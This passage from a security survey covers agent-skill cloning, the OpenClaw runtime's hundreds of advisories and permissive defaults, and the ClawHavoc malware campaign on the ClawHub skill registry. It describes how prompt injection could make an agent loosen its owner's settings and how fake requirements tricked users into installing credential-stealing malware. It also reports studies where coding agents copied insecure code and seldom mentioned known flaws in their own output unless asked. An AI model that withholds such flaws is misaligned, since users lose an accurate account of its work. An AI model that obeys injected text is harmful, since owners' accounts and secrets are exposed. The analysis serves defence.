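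SkillReuse found that 91,792 skills (66.8%) were in at least one clone pair. Of the 1.06 million pairs, 95.3% joined skills by different authors. Some accounts republish other people's skills in bulk, but they don't explain most of the result. Without the ten accounts that published the most skills, the share was still 56.1%.

On a test set of 150 clone pairs and 150 non-clone pairs, SkillReuse had a precision of 95.2% and a recall of 92.7%. All 11 clone pairs it missed were Type IV. Zhu and colleagues used a stricter threshold for the registry, which had a precision of about 98% on the test set.

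Precision may be lower in the registry, where clones are much rarer than in the test set. SkillReuse scored about 5 billion pairs there, so one false alarm in every 5,000 comparisons would produce a million false pairs, nearly as many as it reported. A test with 150 non-clones can't measure such a low error rate. Most of those 150 were deliberately difficult, however, so random pairs should cause fewer errors. Chains of clone links also joined 61,651 skills, 45% of the collection, into one cluster, which is too large to be a single family of copies. The 66.8% is therefore an estimate, but the 14.6% share of exact duplicates is a firm minimum because it doesn't depend on the detector.

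### What the security count includes

Zhu and colleagues then searched the same skills for six kinds of text associated with known security weaknesses. They found 938 matching skills, and 760 of them (81%) had at least one clone. The 938 skills had 16,587 clone links to 6,376 different skills by 2,301 authors.

In 2,676 of the links (16%), the clone matched the same security pattern as the original. The study's introduction calls these skills, but the figure in the results is a number of links. Several links can lead to the same skill, so the number of skills is probably lower.

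A match doesn't prove that a skill has a flaw. Three of the six patterns are for mistakes in code, and the other three are for text used in attacks, which is normal in a skill for security testing. One such skill explains how a tester can gain higher privileges on a Linux machine. It has 22 clones, and 8 of them also contain commands for a reverse shell, a connection that gives someone remote control of a machine.

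| Pattern | Matching skills | Clone links | Links where the clone also matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test inputs for cross-site scripting (running a script in another user's browser) | 613 | 10,224 | 1,535 |
| Inputs for SQL injection | 232 | 5,723 | 1,281 |
| Reverse-shell commands | 37 | 338 | 163 |
| Passwords or keys written into the code | 72 | 687 | 85 |
| Running user input as code | 64 | 1,379 | 106 |
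| Command injection | 24 | 210 | 21 |

A skill can match several patterns, so the rows overlap. The last three rows cover coding mistakes and add up to at most 160 skills and 212 matching links, less than a tenth of the 2,676 links. Even these are text matches and may not be exploitable. Most of the count therefore reflects people copying security-testing skills.

Clones of malicious skills usually lacked the malware. Zhu and colleagues identified 22 skills that carried malware from the ClawHavoc campaign. The closest relatives of these skills shared their legitimate part, but only three clone links led to a skill that also contained the malware. A registry that deleted every clone of a malicious skill would mostly delete legitimate ones, so the links are more useful as a list of skills to inspect.

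### Why a fix doesn't reach the copies

A program that uses a library through a package manager such as npm records the library's name and version. When someone publishes an advisory about that version, a scanner can find the affected programs and warn their owners. A copied skill usually lacks this record. The Agent Skills specification has no dedicated field for a skill's origin, version or dependencies.

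A skill's author can put a version number in an optional block of free-form metadata, but few do. Gao, Baltes and colleagues (2026), in *From Registry to Repository*, found this block in about 13% of skills from the skills.sh registry and 10% of skills in GitHub projects. Some people also removed the licence and author's name when they adapted a skill. Of the marketplaces covered by *Inside the Skill Market* (2026), only ClawHub showed version information, and most skills there had no updates after their first release.

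An author who fixes a skill has no list of the people who copied it, and those people have no version number to check against an advisory. To learn of the fix, they would have to remember where the skill came from and look for changes there.

Few owners seem to update their copied skills when the originals change. Gao and colleagues matched 2,462 software-engineering skills in GitHub projects to their originals on skills.sh. The owners of 1,295 copies (53%) never changed them after adding them. About 520 of these unchanged copies (40.2%) were out of date because the original had since changed. When both the copy and the original had changed, 62.3% of the copies had diverged instead of taking in the original's update. Gao and colleagues didn't separate security fixes from other changes, so the number of copies that missed a security fix is unknown.

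Seddik (2026), in *Skill Constellations*, used the change histories of GitHub repositories to date 2.19 million cases in which a repository acquired a skill, and to identify the earlier repository it likely came from. Only 20.9% of copies adopted a later edit to their source. Seddik cites an earlier study of copied program files, in which 47% to 84% adopted security fixes. The comparison exaggerates the difference, because Seddik counted edits of every kind and people have more reason to adopt a security fix than a change of wording.

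The source that Seddik's method identifies is often a catalogue that redistributes skills. Where an installation tool had recorded the actual source, the method identified it in only 26.7% of cases. A fix can also stop at a catalogue, because the catalogue's owner has to update before the fix can reach copies made from it. The odds that a change would reach every copy of a skill were 3.3 times as high when one owner held them all.

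Edited copies are harder to repair than exact ones. An owner who has rewritten a skill can't replace it with the corrected original without losing those changes, and the author's fix doesn't cover lines that the owner added. *An Empirical Study of Downstream Adaptation for Agent Skills* (Wu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,126 sets of changes that people had made in forks of six popular skill repositories. In 18.6% of them, the new lines matched a security-sensitive pattern, most often a reference to files or values that hold credentials. These matches are not proven flaws.

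### Recording where a skill came from

In April 2026, GitHub (2026) released a preview of "gh skill", a tool that adds some of the missing information to installed skills. It writes the source repository, the version and a fingerprint of the contents into the SKILL.md file, so the record stays with the skill when someone copies the folder to another project. The tool can later compare the fingerprint with the source and offer an update.

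Recording a skill's source helps mainly with new installations. According to GitHub's *gh skill update*, the tool has to ask the user for the source of any skill that lacks this record, such as one copied by hand. The user also has to run the check. Users can pin a skill to one version, which protects them if an attacker later changes the source. But the tool skips pinned skills when it looks for updates, so they can miss security fixes.

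Reviewers can also try to catch dangerous skills before people copy them. Seddik ranked repositories by how likely others were to copy from them, using only data from before April 2026, and estimated that reviewing the top 100 would have prevented 14.9% of later adoptions of high-risk skills, compared with 0.5% for reviewing the 100 repositories with the most stars. "High-risk" describes what a skill can do, such as run a bundled program, and many of these skills are harmless. The estimate assumes that reviewers remove all of them, so a more selective review would prevent fewer adoptions.

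### Settings files that nobody revises

Coding agents also read settings files in a project, such as Claude Code's CLAUDE.md and Cursor's rule files. These tell the agent how to work on the project, and some formats can limit which tools it may use. *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (Madatha, 2026) reports on 6,145 such files collected from a sample of 10,008 public GitHub repositories. Of these files, 58% had only one commit, or saved change, so nobody had revised them since adding them.

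This is partly because the agent files were new, with a median age of four months. Madatha compared them with GitHub Actions workflows, which automate jobs such as testing. Only 14% of the workflows had just one commit, but their median age was 17 months. The difference was smaller after adjusting for age, with a median of 0.4 commits a month for agent files and 0.6 for workflows.

Madatha also found that 10.1% of about 30,600 settings files were exact duplicates of a file in another repository, after excluding groups of copies that existed only because of forks. Four fifths of the settings files were GitHub Actions workflows, and Madatha gives no separate figure for agent files. The share of agent files that were duplicates could be anywhere from zero to about half, depending on how many of the 3,075 duplicates were agent files.

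Fewer than 1% of the agent files declared any limits on tools, though Madatha warns that the program may have missed some declarations because their formats vary. If the figure is roughly right, a copied file usually passes on instructions but no permission settings, safe or unsafe, so the new owner gets the runtime's default permissions.

### Coding agents that repeat insecure code

Insecure code can also spread without anyone deciding to copy it. A coding agent reads a project's existing code before adding to it, and may imitate a flawed part. Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues tested this at ETH Zurich by giving agents identical tasks in projects that differed only in the security of their existing code (*Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, 2026).

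The first experiment had 96 tasks. In each, an agent wrote a new web application in a project that was either empty or contained up to five finished applications, none of which it needed for the task. The researchers prepared a secure and an insecure version of each finished application. They tested the new applications with real attacks, including SQL injection, command injection and path traversal, and measured the share that worked correctly and withstood every attack.

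Compared with an empty project, insecure neighbours lowered this share by an average of 3.4 percentage points across three models, and secure neighbours raised it by 4.4. The gap between the two averaged 7.8 points and was largest for GPT-5.6 Sol, at 12.5. Flaws that couldn't occur in the new application had little effect, so the agents seem to have picked up particular insecure patterns rather than a generally careless style.

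The second experiment used 20 pairs of tasks from five real C and C++ projects. The researchers removed code where a memory-safety flaw had once let the program read or write outside its intended memory, then asked the agent to write the missing code from a short description. Similar code elsewhere in the project contained the necessary safety check in only one task of each pair. The researchers then ran the program on an input known to trigger the old flaw.

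The effect was much larger here. On average across five models, the share of secure results was 35.4 percentage points lower when the similar code was insecure. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it fell from 91% to 42%. This is probably because the agents had to study the surrounding code to complete these tasks, whereas they could ignore the neighbouring applications in the first experiment.

The researchers chose places where a known flaw had occurred and the project contained closely similar code, so the 35.4 points don't describe coding tasks in general. They also counted a result as secure if the program compiled and didn't crash on the one test input, so it could still have had other flaws.

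They then repeated the second experiment with different additions to the prompt:

| Addition to the prompt | Gap between secure and insecure projects, across five models |
|---|---|
| None | 25 to 49 points |
| Follow the project's structure and style | 39 to 55 points |
| Be careful not to bring in bugs from existing code, or follow good security practice | 11 to 32 points |

Telling agents to be careful helped but didn't solve the problem. With the general security reminder, GPT-5.6 Sol produced secure code in every attempt when the existing code was secure, but in only 68% of attempts when it wasn't. In the first experiment, the warning about existing bugs returned Claude Opus 5 to the level it had reached in an empty project, but made no difference for GPT-5.6 Sol. Secure existing code also helped less with this warning than with the instruction to follow the existing style. The warning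 seems to have made agents rely less on existing code, whether or not it was secure.

The experiments used ordinary software, not skills or tool servers. But a hobbyist who copies an example server and asks an agent to add another tool creates a similar situation. If the example pastes input straight into a database query, the agent may do the same in the new tool. Fixing the copied code before asking the agent to extend it removes the flawed example, while a warning in the prompt leaves it there.

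A separate review may catch some of the remaining flaws. When the researchers asked three of the agents whether their flawed C and C++ code contained any bugs, they identified the relevant flaw in 69.9% of cases. When not asked, the agents rarely mentioned it. Claude Opus 5.5 raised the possibility in 11.8% of its final messages about flawed code, and three of the five models never did. The researchers asked only about code that had the flaw, so the test doesn't measure how often an agent would report a bug in sound code.

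## OpenClaw: a hobby project under mass audit

OpenClaw is an agent runtime that people install on their own computers and instruct through chat apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram. Developer Peter Steinberger released the first version on 24 November 2025 as a weekend project. By mid-April 2026, OpenClaw had 470 security advisories.

### From weekend project to 200,000 stars

Li, Shu and colleagues (2026) trace the project's history in *ASTELD*. The first version, Clawdbot, ran only on macOS, took instructions over WhatsApp and had no plugins. It drew modest attention for two months. Steinberger renamed it Moltbot on 27 January 2026, after Anthropic raised trademark concerns, then renamed it OpenClaw two days later. The renamed version worked with models from several companies and came with the ClawHub registry.

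OpenClaw gained 60,000 GitHub stars within four days. By mid-February it had 200,000, according to Fort's *AISLE Becomes the #1 Source for OpenClaw Security Disclosures*, a post for the security company AISLE. On 3 March it passed React, a library for building web pages that had collected about 243,000 stars in ten years. Stars are bookmarks, so these figures measure attention rather than installations.

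The project was slower to organize its security work. Li, Shu and colleagues found that it had no security response team in its first weeks as a community project. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) adds that it lacked a mature process for handling reports when researchers became most interested in it. In mid-February, 3,400 proposed code changes were waiting for a decision, and Fort wrote that very few people had been auditing the code. Steinberger joined OpenAI that month, and the project began moving to a foundation that OpenAI supports.

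The maintainers could still fix a serious flaw quickly. CVE-2026-25253 (CVSS score 8.8) allowed cross-site WebSocket hijacking, in which a malicious web page uses the visitor's browser to connect to a service that trusts that browser. One click could let an attacker run code on the user's machine. According to SecurityWeek, OpenClaw released a fix in version 2026.1.29 on 29 January, three days before the security firm Depthfirst disclosed the flaw. The fix was incomplete, and an attacker could still get around the sandbox, so OpenClaw released version 2026.1.30.

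### How a message becomes a command

OpenClaw has more parts than the small tool servers described earlier. Suppose its owner sends a Telegram message asking it to sort a folder of photographs. A channel adapter, the code that connects OpenClaw to Telegram, checks that the sender is on a list of permitted people and passes the message to the gateway. The gateway is the central program, which authenticates whatever connects to it and carries messages between the other parts.

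Another part builds the prompt and sends it to the language model. If the model's output calls for a shell command, the gateway forwards the command to a separate process on the owner's machine. That process compares the command with a list of permitted commands, checks whether it needs the owner's approval, and runs it. The command runs inside a container if a sandbox is switched on; otherwise it runs directly on the machine, with full access to its files.

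One message therefore passes through several programs that each have to know who sent it and what that person may do.

### 470 advisories in eleven weeks

Suwansathit and colleagues, at Texas A&M University, classified 470 advisories from 31 January to 15 April 2026. They divide them into three waves:

- 73 advisories from 31 January to 16 February, or about 4 a day.
- 150 from 17 to 28 February, or more than 12 a day, while the maintainers were still merging fixes for the first wave.
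- 247 from 1 March to 15 April, or about 5 a day.

The first wave seems to have had several independent sources, although it has been described as a coordinated audit. AISLE, the largest single source, found 15 of the 73 flaws with an autonomous AI system.

Other counts are much lower. Li, Shu and colleagues cite public trackers that listed just over 100 advisories and 10 CVE numbers by April. They also say disclosure peaked in March, when one tracker added nine entries in four days. The Texas data show a peak in February, at several times that rate. If a tracker records only some of the advisories, both its total and the timing of its peak can be wrong.

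| Part of OpenClaw | Advisories by April | Share in April | Share in February |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | 121 | 25.7% | 21.1% |
| Message channels | 119 | 25.3% | 18.4% |
| Command policy | 77 | 16.4% | 24.2% |
| Passing tool calls to the tools | 69 | 14.7% | 21.1% |
| Sandbox | 39 | 8.3% | 8.9% |
| Plugins and skills | 28 | 6.0% | 3.7% |
| Text that the model reads | 11 | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Three other parts | 6 | 1.3% | 0% |

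The February column covers the first 190 advisories, of which the command policy had the largest share. Its count rose from 46 to 77 by April, but its share fell because reports about the gateway and the channels grew faster. The shares partly reflect where researchers chose to look each month, so severity is a better reason to single out the gateway. Of its advisories, 45% were critical (7) or high-severity (47).

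Prompt injection is probably a bigger problem than the 2.3% in the table suggests. OpenClaw's *Security trust model* says that the maintainers close a report without action if it relies on prompt injection alone and doesn't bypass a login, a policy or the sandbox. Such reports rarely become advisories, even if the attack works often.

### Why the same mistakes recurred

Suwansathit and colleagues trace most of the flaws to OpenClaw's lack of a common policy on whom and what to trust. Each part of the system handled trust on its own, often separately at each place in the code.

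OpenClaw supported 15 messaging platforms, and each adapter had its own code for checking senders. Several identified people by details that can change, such as their name on the platform, so an outsider could pass the check by taking a permitted person's name. Comparing permanent account numbers prevents this, but the maintainers had to find and fix the mistake in one adapter after another.

The command policy tried to recognize a command from its text, but people can write the same command in many ways, so a forbidden one could get past the check. OpenClaw didn't enforce the sandbox's isolation itself, so the protection was only as strong as the container's configuration.

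Separate decisions also let small flaws add up. Suwansathit and colleagues describe three flaws, each rated moderate or high in its advisory, that together let an attacker run code on the host machine without logging in. Severity scores rate each flaw separately, so they don't reflect the combined risk. Repairing one part may break this chain, but the other parts still rely on uncoordinated checks.

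Two advisories show what individual flaws looked like. GitLab lists the first and OSV, a public database of vulnerabilities, the second.

| Class | Cause | Effect | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path traversal | The gateway built the path of a conversation file from a session name without checking where it led | A logged-in caller could make the gateway read or write files outside the session folder | Update to a version later than 2026.2.9 |
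| Incomplete blocklist (high) | The gateway listed the settings that the agent must not change, instead of those it may | The agent could save changes to settings that only the owner should control | Version 2026.4.23 allows changes only to a short list of settings |

Although only the owner's agent could reach the second flaw, the maintainers rated it high severity because they don't treat the model as trusted. A prompt injection could have made the agent loosen the owner's settings, and the change would have remained after the conversation ended.

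A single component that made every trust decision would be easier to check, but a mistake in it would affect every channel and tool. Moving to this design would also mean rewriting code throughout the project.

### Purpose-built rules for finding flaws

The audit by Zhang and colleagues at the University at Buffalo provides separate evidence that the flaws followed patterns. Their own static-analysis rules detected 67% to 75% of the OpenClaw flaws in their test, while standard rules detected only 14% to 22%.

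They started with 446 advisories about the source code and divided them by publication date. They used the earlier 229 to write 47 rules for the analysis engine Semgrep and 30 for another engine, CodeQL. Each rule describes a pattern behind at least one known flaw, such as a web request to an unchecked address supplied by the model. They collected the other 217 advisories only after finishing the rules, so they couldn't have tailored the rules to the test advisories.

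The rules did almost as well on the later advisories as on the earlier ones, with a difference of less than 4 percentage points, so most of the later flaws must have resembled patterns that were already public. Developers may have kept making the same mistakes in new code, or researchers may have been finding them in old code. Splitting the advisories by date can't distinguish these explanations, because an advisory's date shows when someone published the flaw, not when a developer introduced it.

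The rules also raise many false alarms, so Zhang and colleagues recommend an additional filter before anyone uses the rules routinely. Without it, volunteer maintainers would have even more reports to read.

OpenClaw reports in *How OpenClaw Got Safer in Public* that it examines code with CodeQL, Semgrep, an OpenAI security tool and the project's own checks before adding it to the program. If CodeQL and Semgrep ran only with standard rules, the Buffalo results suggest that they would miss most flaws of this kind, so catching those flaws would depend heavily on the project's own checks.

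### The Trail of Bits review

Trail of Bits, the security firm that examined how MCP software stores keys, reviewed OpenClaw in 2026 through *Patch the Planet*, OpenAI's programme for open-source projects. OpenClaw published a recap in September. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026), an AI-generated summary of that recap, reports 24 confirmed flaws: 2 of high severity, 16 medium, 6 low and none critical. Researchers searched the code with help from OpenAI's Codex, and specialists at Trail of Bits then checked the findings.

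Four kinds of mistake recurred:

- A permission didn't carry over correctly when the agent carried out a request in several steps.
- Different parts of the program used different names for the same thing, so a rule about one name could miss another.
- The program checked one file or action and then used a different one.
- A task that was already running kept its access after the owner had withdrawn it.

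The first three resemble the problem Suwansathit and colleagues described in April, because they arise when one part of the program relies on a decision made in another. Five months of repairs had not removed that type of flaw, although the severity of flaws overall seems to have fallen. Of the 24 flaws, 2 (8%) were rated high and none critical, whereas 45% of the gateway's earlier advisories were rated high or critical. However, different people may have assigned these ratings, and a reviewer who looks closely at the whole program will also record small flaws that an outside researcher wouldn't report.

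According to ClawBeat, the maintainers fixed all the flaws that needed action in versions 2026.8.1 and 2026.7.33. The review was connected to the project because OpenAI ran the programme, supports OpenClaw and employs its founder. Trail of Bits is a separate company, but these results come from the project's account of its work.

### The defaults of version 2.0

Version 2026.8.1, released on 30 August 2026, is also called OpenClaw 2.0. *OpenClaw 2.0, Accidentally* (Rudolph, 2026) describes it as the project's largest update by far, with more than 16,000 code changes from 933 contributors. That was about half of all the changes the project had ever accepted. The developers also shortened the installation by removing some settings and moving others to a later stage.

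The Register criticized the release for its security defaults. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw 2.0 pours glitter on slow-burning security dumpster fire* (2026), an AI-generated summary of the article, reports that by default the sandbox is off and the new store for passwords and keys doesn't encrypt them. OpenClaw's documentation confirms both.

| Setting | Default | What the maintainers say about it |
|---|---|---|
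| Sandbox | Off, so commands run directly on the machine | OpenClaw is a personal assistant for one trusted person |
| Approval of commands | The agent doesn't ask | This is "intentional UX", meaning a deliberate choice for ease of use |
| Stored secrets | Unencrypted | File permissions protect them |
| Access to conversations | An unsandboxed agent with tools can read the conversations of every agent on the same gateway | Everyone who uses one gateway should trust the others |
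| Network | The gateway accepts connections only from the same machine | It refuses to listen more widely without a working login |

OpenClaw's *The trust boundary* describes the standard installation as serving a single trusted operator. The maintainers expect companies to configure stricter settings themselves, and they advise people who don't trust each other to run separate gateways, preferably under separate accounts or on separate machines. On this view, a prompt before every command would mostly interrupt someone who had already decided to let the agent act. They also say that earlier hardening took features away from ordinary users to stop attacks that most of them would never face.

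This reasoning covers the owner's instructions but not prompt injection, which can reach an agent through email even if it has only one user. Under the OpenClaw trust model, owners should assume that an attacker can manipulate the AI model and should limit the damage that would result. A sandbox limits that damage, but new users have to find it and turn it on. Once enabled, the sandbox is fairly strict by default. In a standard container, the agent has no network access and can't change the system files.

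The two criticized defaults also make each other worse. Version 2.0 can insert a protected password into an approved web request without showing it to the model, which is an improvement over keeping a key in a configuration file. But OpenClaw warns in its documentation that an agent can bypass this protection by opening any readable file that stores a password as plain text. Since the password store is unencrypted and an unsandboxed agent normally has its owner's file permissions, the agent may be able to read the store.

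The security section of OpenClaw's *v2026.8.1* release notes gives no reason for leaving the password store unencrypted. The trust model partly explains the choice, because it treats anyone who can change OpenClaw's files as a trusted operator. Encryption would also do little against an attacker who controls the running program, which has to decrypt the passwords to use them. It would help if someone copied the files from a backup or a stolen disk. Owners who want more protection can connect OpenClaw to an external password manager such as 1Password or HashiCorp Vault.

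Other changes in 2.0 are stricter. An approval now applies to the exact command the owner saw, and if the command runs a script, OpenClaw checks that the script hasn't changed since the approval. Owners can limit a session to reading files or to working in one folder. But sessions that existed before the update keep their old permissions, so installing the new version alone doesn't apply the tighter limits to them.

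The release also makes it easier to share an agent. TechSpot reports that an administrator can let other people watch a live session, suggest changes to it or take part. OpenClaw's documentation describes the new roles as guardrails for colleagues who trust each other, not a barrier against a hostile user. The maintainers' case for loose defaults is weaker for a shared agent than for one on a single person's laptop, because each extra participant is another account an attacker could take over.

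An earlier experiment led to a dispute over the same defaults. The February 2026 paper *Agents of Chaos* described how twenty researchers attacked six OpenClaw agents over two weeks and caused serious failures. OpenClaw objects that the researchers gave the agents administrator rights and broad shell access without a sandbox, switched off the guardrails, and then presented the results as what users get "out of the box". The complaint about administrator rights and guardrails is reasonable. But according to the project's own documentation, shell access without a sandbox is now the standard setup, so that part of the experiment resembles ordinary use.

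### How many installations strangers could reach

The first count dates from late January 2026. Kaspersky's *Don't get pinched* reports that a researcher known as @fmdz387 used Shodan to find nearly 1,000 OpenClaw installations on the public internet that required no login. Another researcher, Jamieson O'Reilly, used such access to reach API keys, Slack accounts and months of private conversations, and could run commands with full administrator rights.

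Later figures are far higher. CoClaw's *The OpenClaw Security Nightmare*, citing Sophos and CSO Online, reports between 21,000 and 42,000 publicly accessible installations. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work that found tens of thousands of installations exposed and vulnerable to remote code execution.

Growth explains part of the difference, since the January search took place around the time of the final renaming, before most of the publicity. The searches also counted different things. The first figure covers installations without any login, while the range of 21,000 to 42,000 covers all those that a stranger could reach, some of which may have asked for a password. "Open to remote code execution" is a third category, which can include an installation that runs an old version with a known flaw, even with a login.

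The smallest number is therefore the most direct evidence of open access, but also the oldest. The larger ones better indicate how many machines an attacker could try. None of them gives the share of users affected, which would require a reliable total. Fort wrote in February that millions of people were running OpenClaw. If there were one million installations, 42,000 would be about 4%.

Owners usually had to do something to expose an installation, because the gateway accepted only local connections by default. The February advisories that GitLab reproduces already describe this default. But OpenClaw also trusted connections from the same machine, which Kaspersky identifies as the core of the problem. Many people who put a program online place a proxy in front of it, often on the same machine. Requests from the internet then reach the program through the proxy and can look local, so OpenClaw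 could trust strangers as if they were the owner. The Inspector and NemoClaw had made similar assumptions about local connections.

The current gateway listens on other network connections only if a login is required, which prevents the simplest form of exposure. This doesn't protect old copies that nobody updates or, by itself, fix a badly configured proxy.

### Poor code or unusual scrutiny

OpenClaw's figures give some support to its explanation that its advisory count reflects the attention it gets, though the project has an obvious interest in saying so. Between 10 January and 30 April, it received 1,309 reports through GitHub. The maintainers published 535 as advisories and closed 746 (57%) as invalid. Of the 109 reports that claimed a critical flaw, they published 14 and rejected 95. That 13% acceptance rate, compared with 43% for the other reports, suggests that many people exaggerated.

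The post gives examples of invalid reports, such as one that plugins can run code, which they are designed to do. It also calls each CVE against OpenClaw a "career trophy" for the person who finds it. AI tools have made it easier to search for vulnerabilities, as AISLE's 15 findings in a couple of weeks show. At the busiest times, the project received about fifteen reports a day, and its maintainers, most of whom have other jobs, had to decide which ones described a real problem.

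The flaws were real, although scrutiny can explain why people found so many of them. The maintainers themselves accepted the 535 published advisories, which describe mistakes in logins, permissions, approvals and the sandbox. Many of these mistakes were basic, such as trusting a name that its owner can change. The pace of work probably contributed. Before version 2.0, the project had published 106 releases in 230 days, or about one every two days, which left little time to review how a change in one part affected the others.

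The maintainers also decide what counts as a flaw. Their rules exclude attacks that use only prompt injection and complaints about the permissive defaults. Someone who thinks a safe agent should withstand a malicious email would accept some of the 746 rejected reports. The rules are still useful because, without a written description of what the program should prevent, maintainers and researchers would have to argue about that again for every report.

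New reports had dropped considerably by the end of April. The project credits its hardening, but the drop could also mean that fewer people were looking for flaws, because interest was fading. After 24 March, OpenClaw gained fewer than 1,000 stars a day, down from an average of about 6,600 in February.

The advisory count is strong evidence that OpenClaw's early versions were unsafe for people who gave them access to email, passwords and a shell, but poor evidence that OpenClaw is less safe than smaller runtimes such as Nanobot or PicoClaw, which may have few advisories because few people have examined them. For a fair comparison, the same auditors would have to spend the same time on each program, use the same definition of a flaw, and account for OpenClaw's much larger number of connections to outside services.

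## ClawHub: malicious skills and the screening of a marketplace

In the first weeks of ClawHub, OpenClaw's public registry for skills, anyone with a GitHub account at least one week old could publish a skill, and uploads appeared on the site with almost no screening. In late January and early February 2026, criminals used the registry to spread malware that steals passwords and cryptocurrency.

### The ClawHavoc campaign

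Antiy CERT's *ClawHavoc*, a report by the response team of a Chinese security company, dates the first malicious skill to 27 January 2026. A few more appeared over the next two days. On 31 January, seven accounts published 386 malicious skills, one of which published 354. OpenSourceMalware gives similar figures, with 28 skills from 27 to 29 January and 386 from 31 January to 2 February.

The security company Koi (2026) disclosed the campaign on 1 February. Its researcher Oren Yomtov had examined all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub with the help of his OpenClaw agent, and he checked every finding himself. He identified 341 malicious skills, 11.9% of the registry. Koi attributes 335 of these to one operation, which it named ClawHavoc, because they all used nearly the same tactics.

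The skills posed as tools that OpenClaw users were likely to search for:

| Disguise | Skills |
|---|---|
| Cryptocurrency wallets and trackers | 111 |
| YouTube tools | 57 |
| Finance and social media tools | 51 |
| Trading bots for Polymarket, a prediction market | 34 |
| Variants of ClawHub's own name | 29 |
| Automatic updaters | 28 |
| Google Workspace tools | 17 |
| Trackers of Ethereum transaction fees | 15 |
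| Finders of "lost" bitcoin | 3 |

The rows add up to 345 instead of 335, so Koi probably put a few skills in more than one group.

Each skill's documentation falsely listed another program as a requirement and included instructions for installing it. That program was malware. *MalSkillBench* (2026) found a false requirement of this kind in 607 of 703 malicious skills from ClawHub (86.3%). The attack relied on users who were used to installing extra components for AI tools and saw nothing unusual in one more, and it did not require a mistake in OpenClaw's code.

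On Macs, the malware was Atomic macOS Stealer, which its makers rent to other criminals for $500 to $1,000 a month. It collects passwords from browsers and the system keychain, data from more than 60 kinds of cryptocurrency wallet, Telegram conversations, documents, and the SSH keys that give access to other machines. On Windows, the skills delivered a program that records keystrokes. Computers that run an agent are especially valuable targets because they often also hold keys to the owner's email, calendar and paid AI services. Underhill (2026) adds in *Hundreds of Malicious Skills Found in OpenClaw’s ClawHub* that the campaign focused on people who kept OpenClaw running all the time, often on a dedicated Mac mini.

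OpenClaw's sandbox gives little protection here, because the user installs the malware by hand, outside the sandbox. Deleting the skill doesn't remove the malware. Antiy CERT advises users to delete the skill and replace every password and token connected to OpenClaw. Users should clean the machine before replacing these credentials, since malware that is still running could steal the new ones.

The other six malicious skills worked differently. Three came with a fake login tool. Two were Polymarket search tools with a backdoor that gave an attacker remote control of the machine. The last posed as a weather tool and sent the agent's stored API keys to an outside address.

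The campaign required few resources. As Li and colleagues point out, a publisher needed only one SKILL.md file and an account, and no marketplace tied accounts to a verified identity, so ClawHub couldn't distinguish the attackers from other new publishers. The attackers also inflated download counts and ratings to rank their skills above legitimate ones.

### Why later totals exceed 1,000

By 5 February, Antiy CERT had counted 1,184 malicious packages from 12 accounts, two of which had published 1,067 of the packages (90%). Antiy CERT searched the registry's whole history, including packages that ClawHub had already removed, whereas Koi had counted the malicious skills on the site at one moment.

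The 1,184 malicious skills can't be treated as a share of the 3,498 skills ClawHub listed when Antiy CERT published its report, because most of the 1,184 were no longer listed by then. Dividing one number by the other gives 34%, which overstates the share of listed skills that were malicious. Antiy CERT found 60 malicious packages from one account that were still available, with 14,285 downloads in total.

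Li and colleagues describe all 1,184 malicious packages as part of one coordinated campaign, ClawHavoc. Antiy CERT says the links between the accounts need further analysis, so the figure is better read as a count of malicious packages than as the size of the campaign.

On 16 February, Koi updated its count of malicious skills to 824, more than double its total two weeks earlier. The count included some skills that posed as security scanners. ClawHub had grown even faster, to more than 10,700 skills. Even if all 824 had still been on the site, they would have made up 7.7% of it, down from 11.9%.

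### Why the audits disagree

Other published rates are both higher and lower than Koi's 11.9%. Bitdefender reported malware in about 17% of the OpenClaw skills it analysed in the first weeks, according to Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. *ClawdPwned*, a workshop paper from the machine-learning conference ICLR, classified 49 of 2,556 skills (1.9%) as "likely malicious". *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) reports 76 malicious skills, mostly from a historical copy of ClawHub. Its researchers confirmed these by hand but didn't have time to review everything their scanner had flagged, so 76 is a minimum.

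The latest figures come from ClawHub's own automated review, published in *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026). As of 31 May, the review had labelled 206 of 67,453 skills (0.3%) malicious and another 37.8% suspicious.

| Audit | Skills examined | Result | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 31,132 from two other marketplaces, December 2025 | 26.1%, including 5.2% with high-severity patterns | Any risky pattern, whether malicious or careless |
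| Koi | 2,857 on ClawHub, by 1 February 2026 | 341 (11.9%) | Malicious skills, each checked by a researcher |
| *ClawdPwned* | 2,556 from ClawHub | 49 (1.9%) | Skills judged likely to be malicious |
| Koc and colleagues | 67,453 on ClawHub, 31 May 2026 | 206 (0.3%) | Skills that the registry's own review labelled malicious |

Timing probably explains much of the difference between Koi and *ClawdPwned*. Most of the ClawHavoc skills appeared on 31 January, and ClawHub removed many of them within days. A copy of the registry made shortly before the mass upload, or after the removals, would contain few of them. The collection sizes are consistent with this, since Koi's 2,857 skills minus the 341 malicious ones leaves 2,516, close to the 2,556 in *ClawdPwned*.

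Koi's rate also depends almost entirely on one group of criminals, who uploaded many skills that used the same trick under different names. Without that group's 335 ClawHavoc skills, the rate would have been 6 in 2,522, or 0.2%. Neither rate gives a user's chance of installing malware, since people don't choose skills at random.

The definitions differ as well. *ClawdPwned* assessed skills against the OWASP LLM Top 10, a widely used list of risks in language-model applications. One of the paper's examples is a shopping skill that collects full credit card details and makes purchases on its own. That is clearly dangerous, but a reviewer looking only for malware might not count it. Some of the paper's other figures are unclear. It reports that 92.4% of the malicious skills disclosed sensitive information, but no whole number out of 49 gives that percentage, so the figure must refer to a different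 group.

The registry's 0.3% figure covers the skills left on ClawHub after four months of removals, and it is based on an AI model's judgement. Koc and colleagues warn against treating these labels as established fact. A "malicious" label can also mean that a skill breaks ClawHub's rules. One example is a browser tool that its publisher advertised for getting past websites' bot defences. It might not harm the person who installs it, but ClawHub can reasonably refuse to distribute it.

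### Correcting the 26.1% rate

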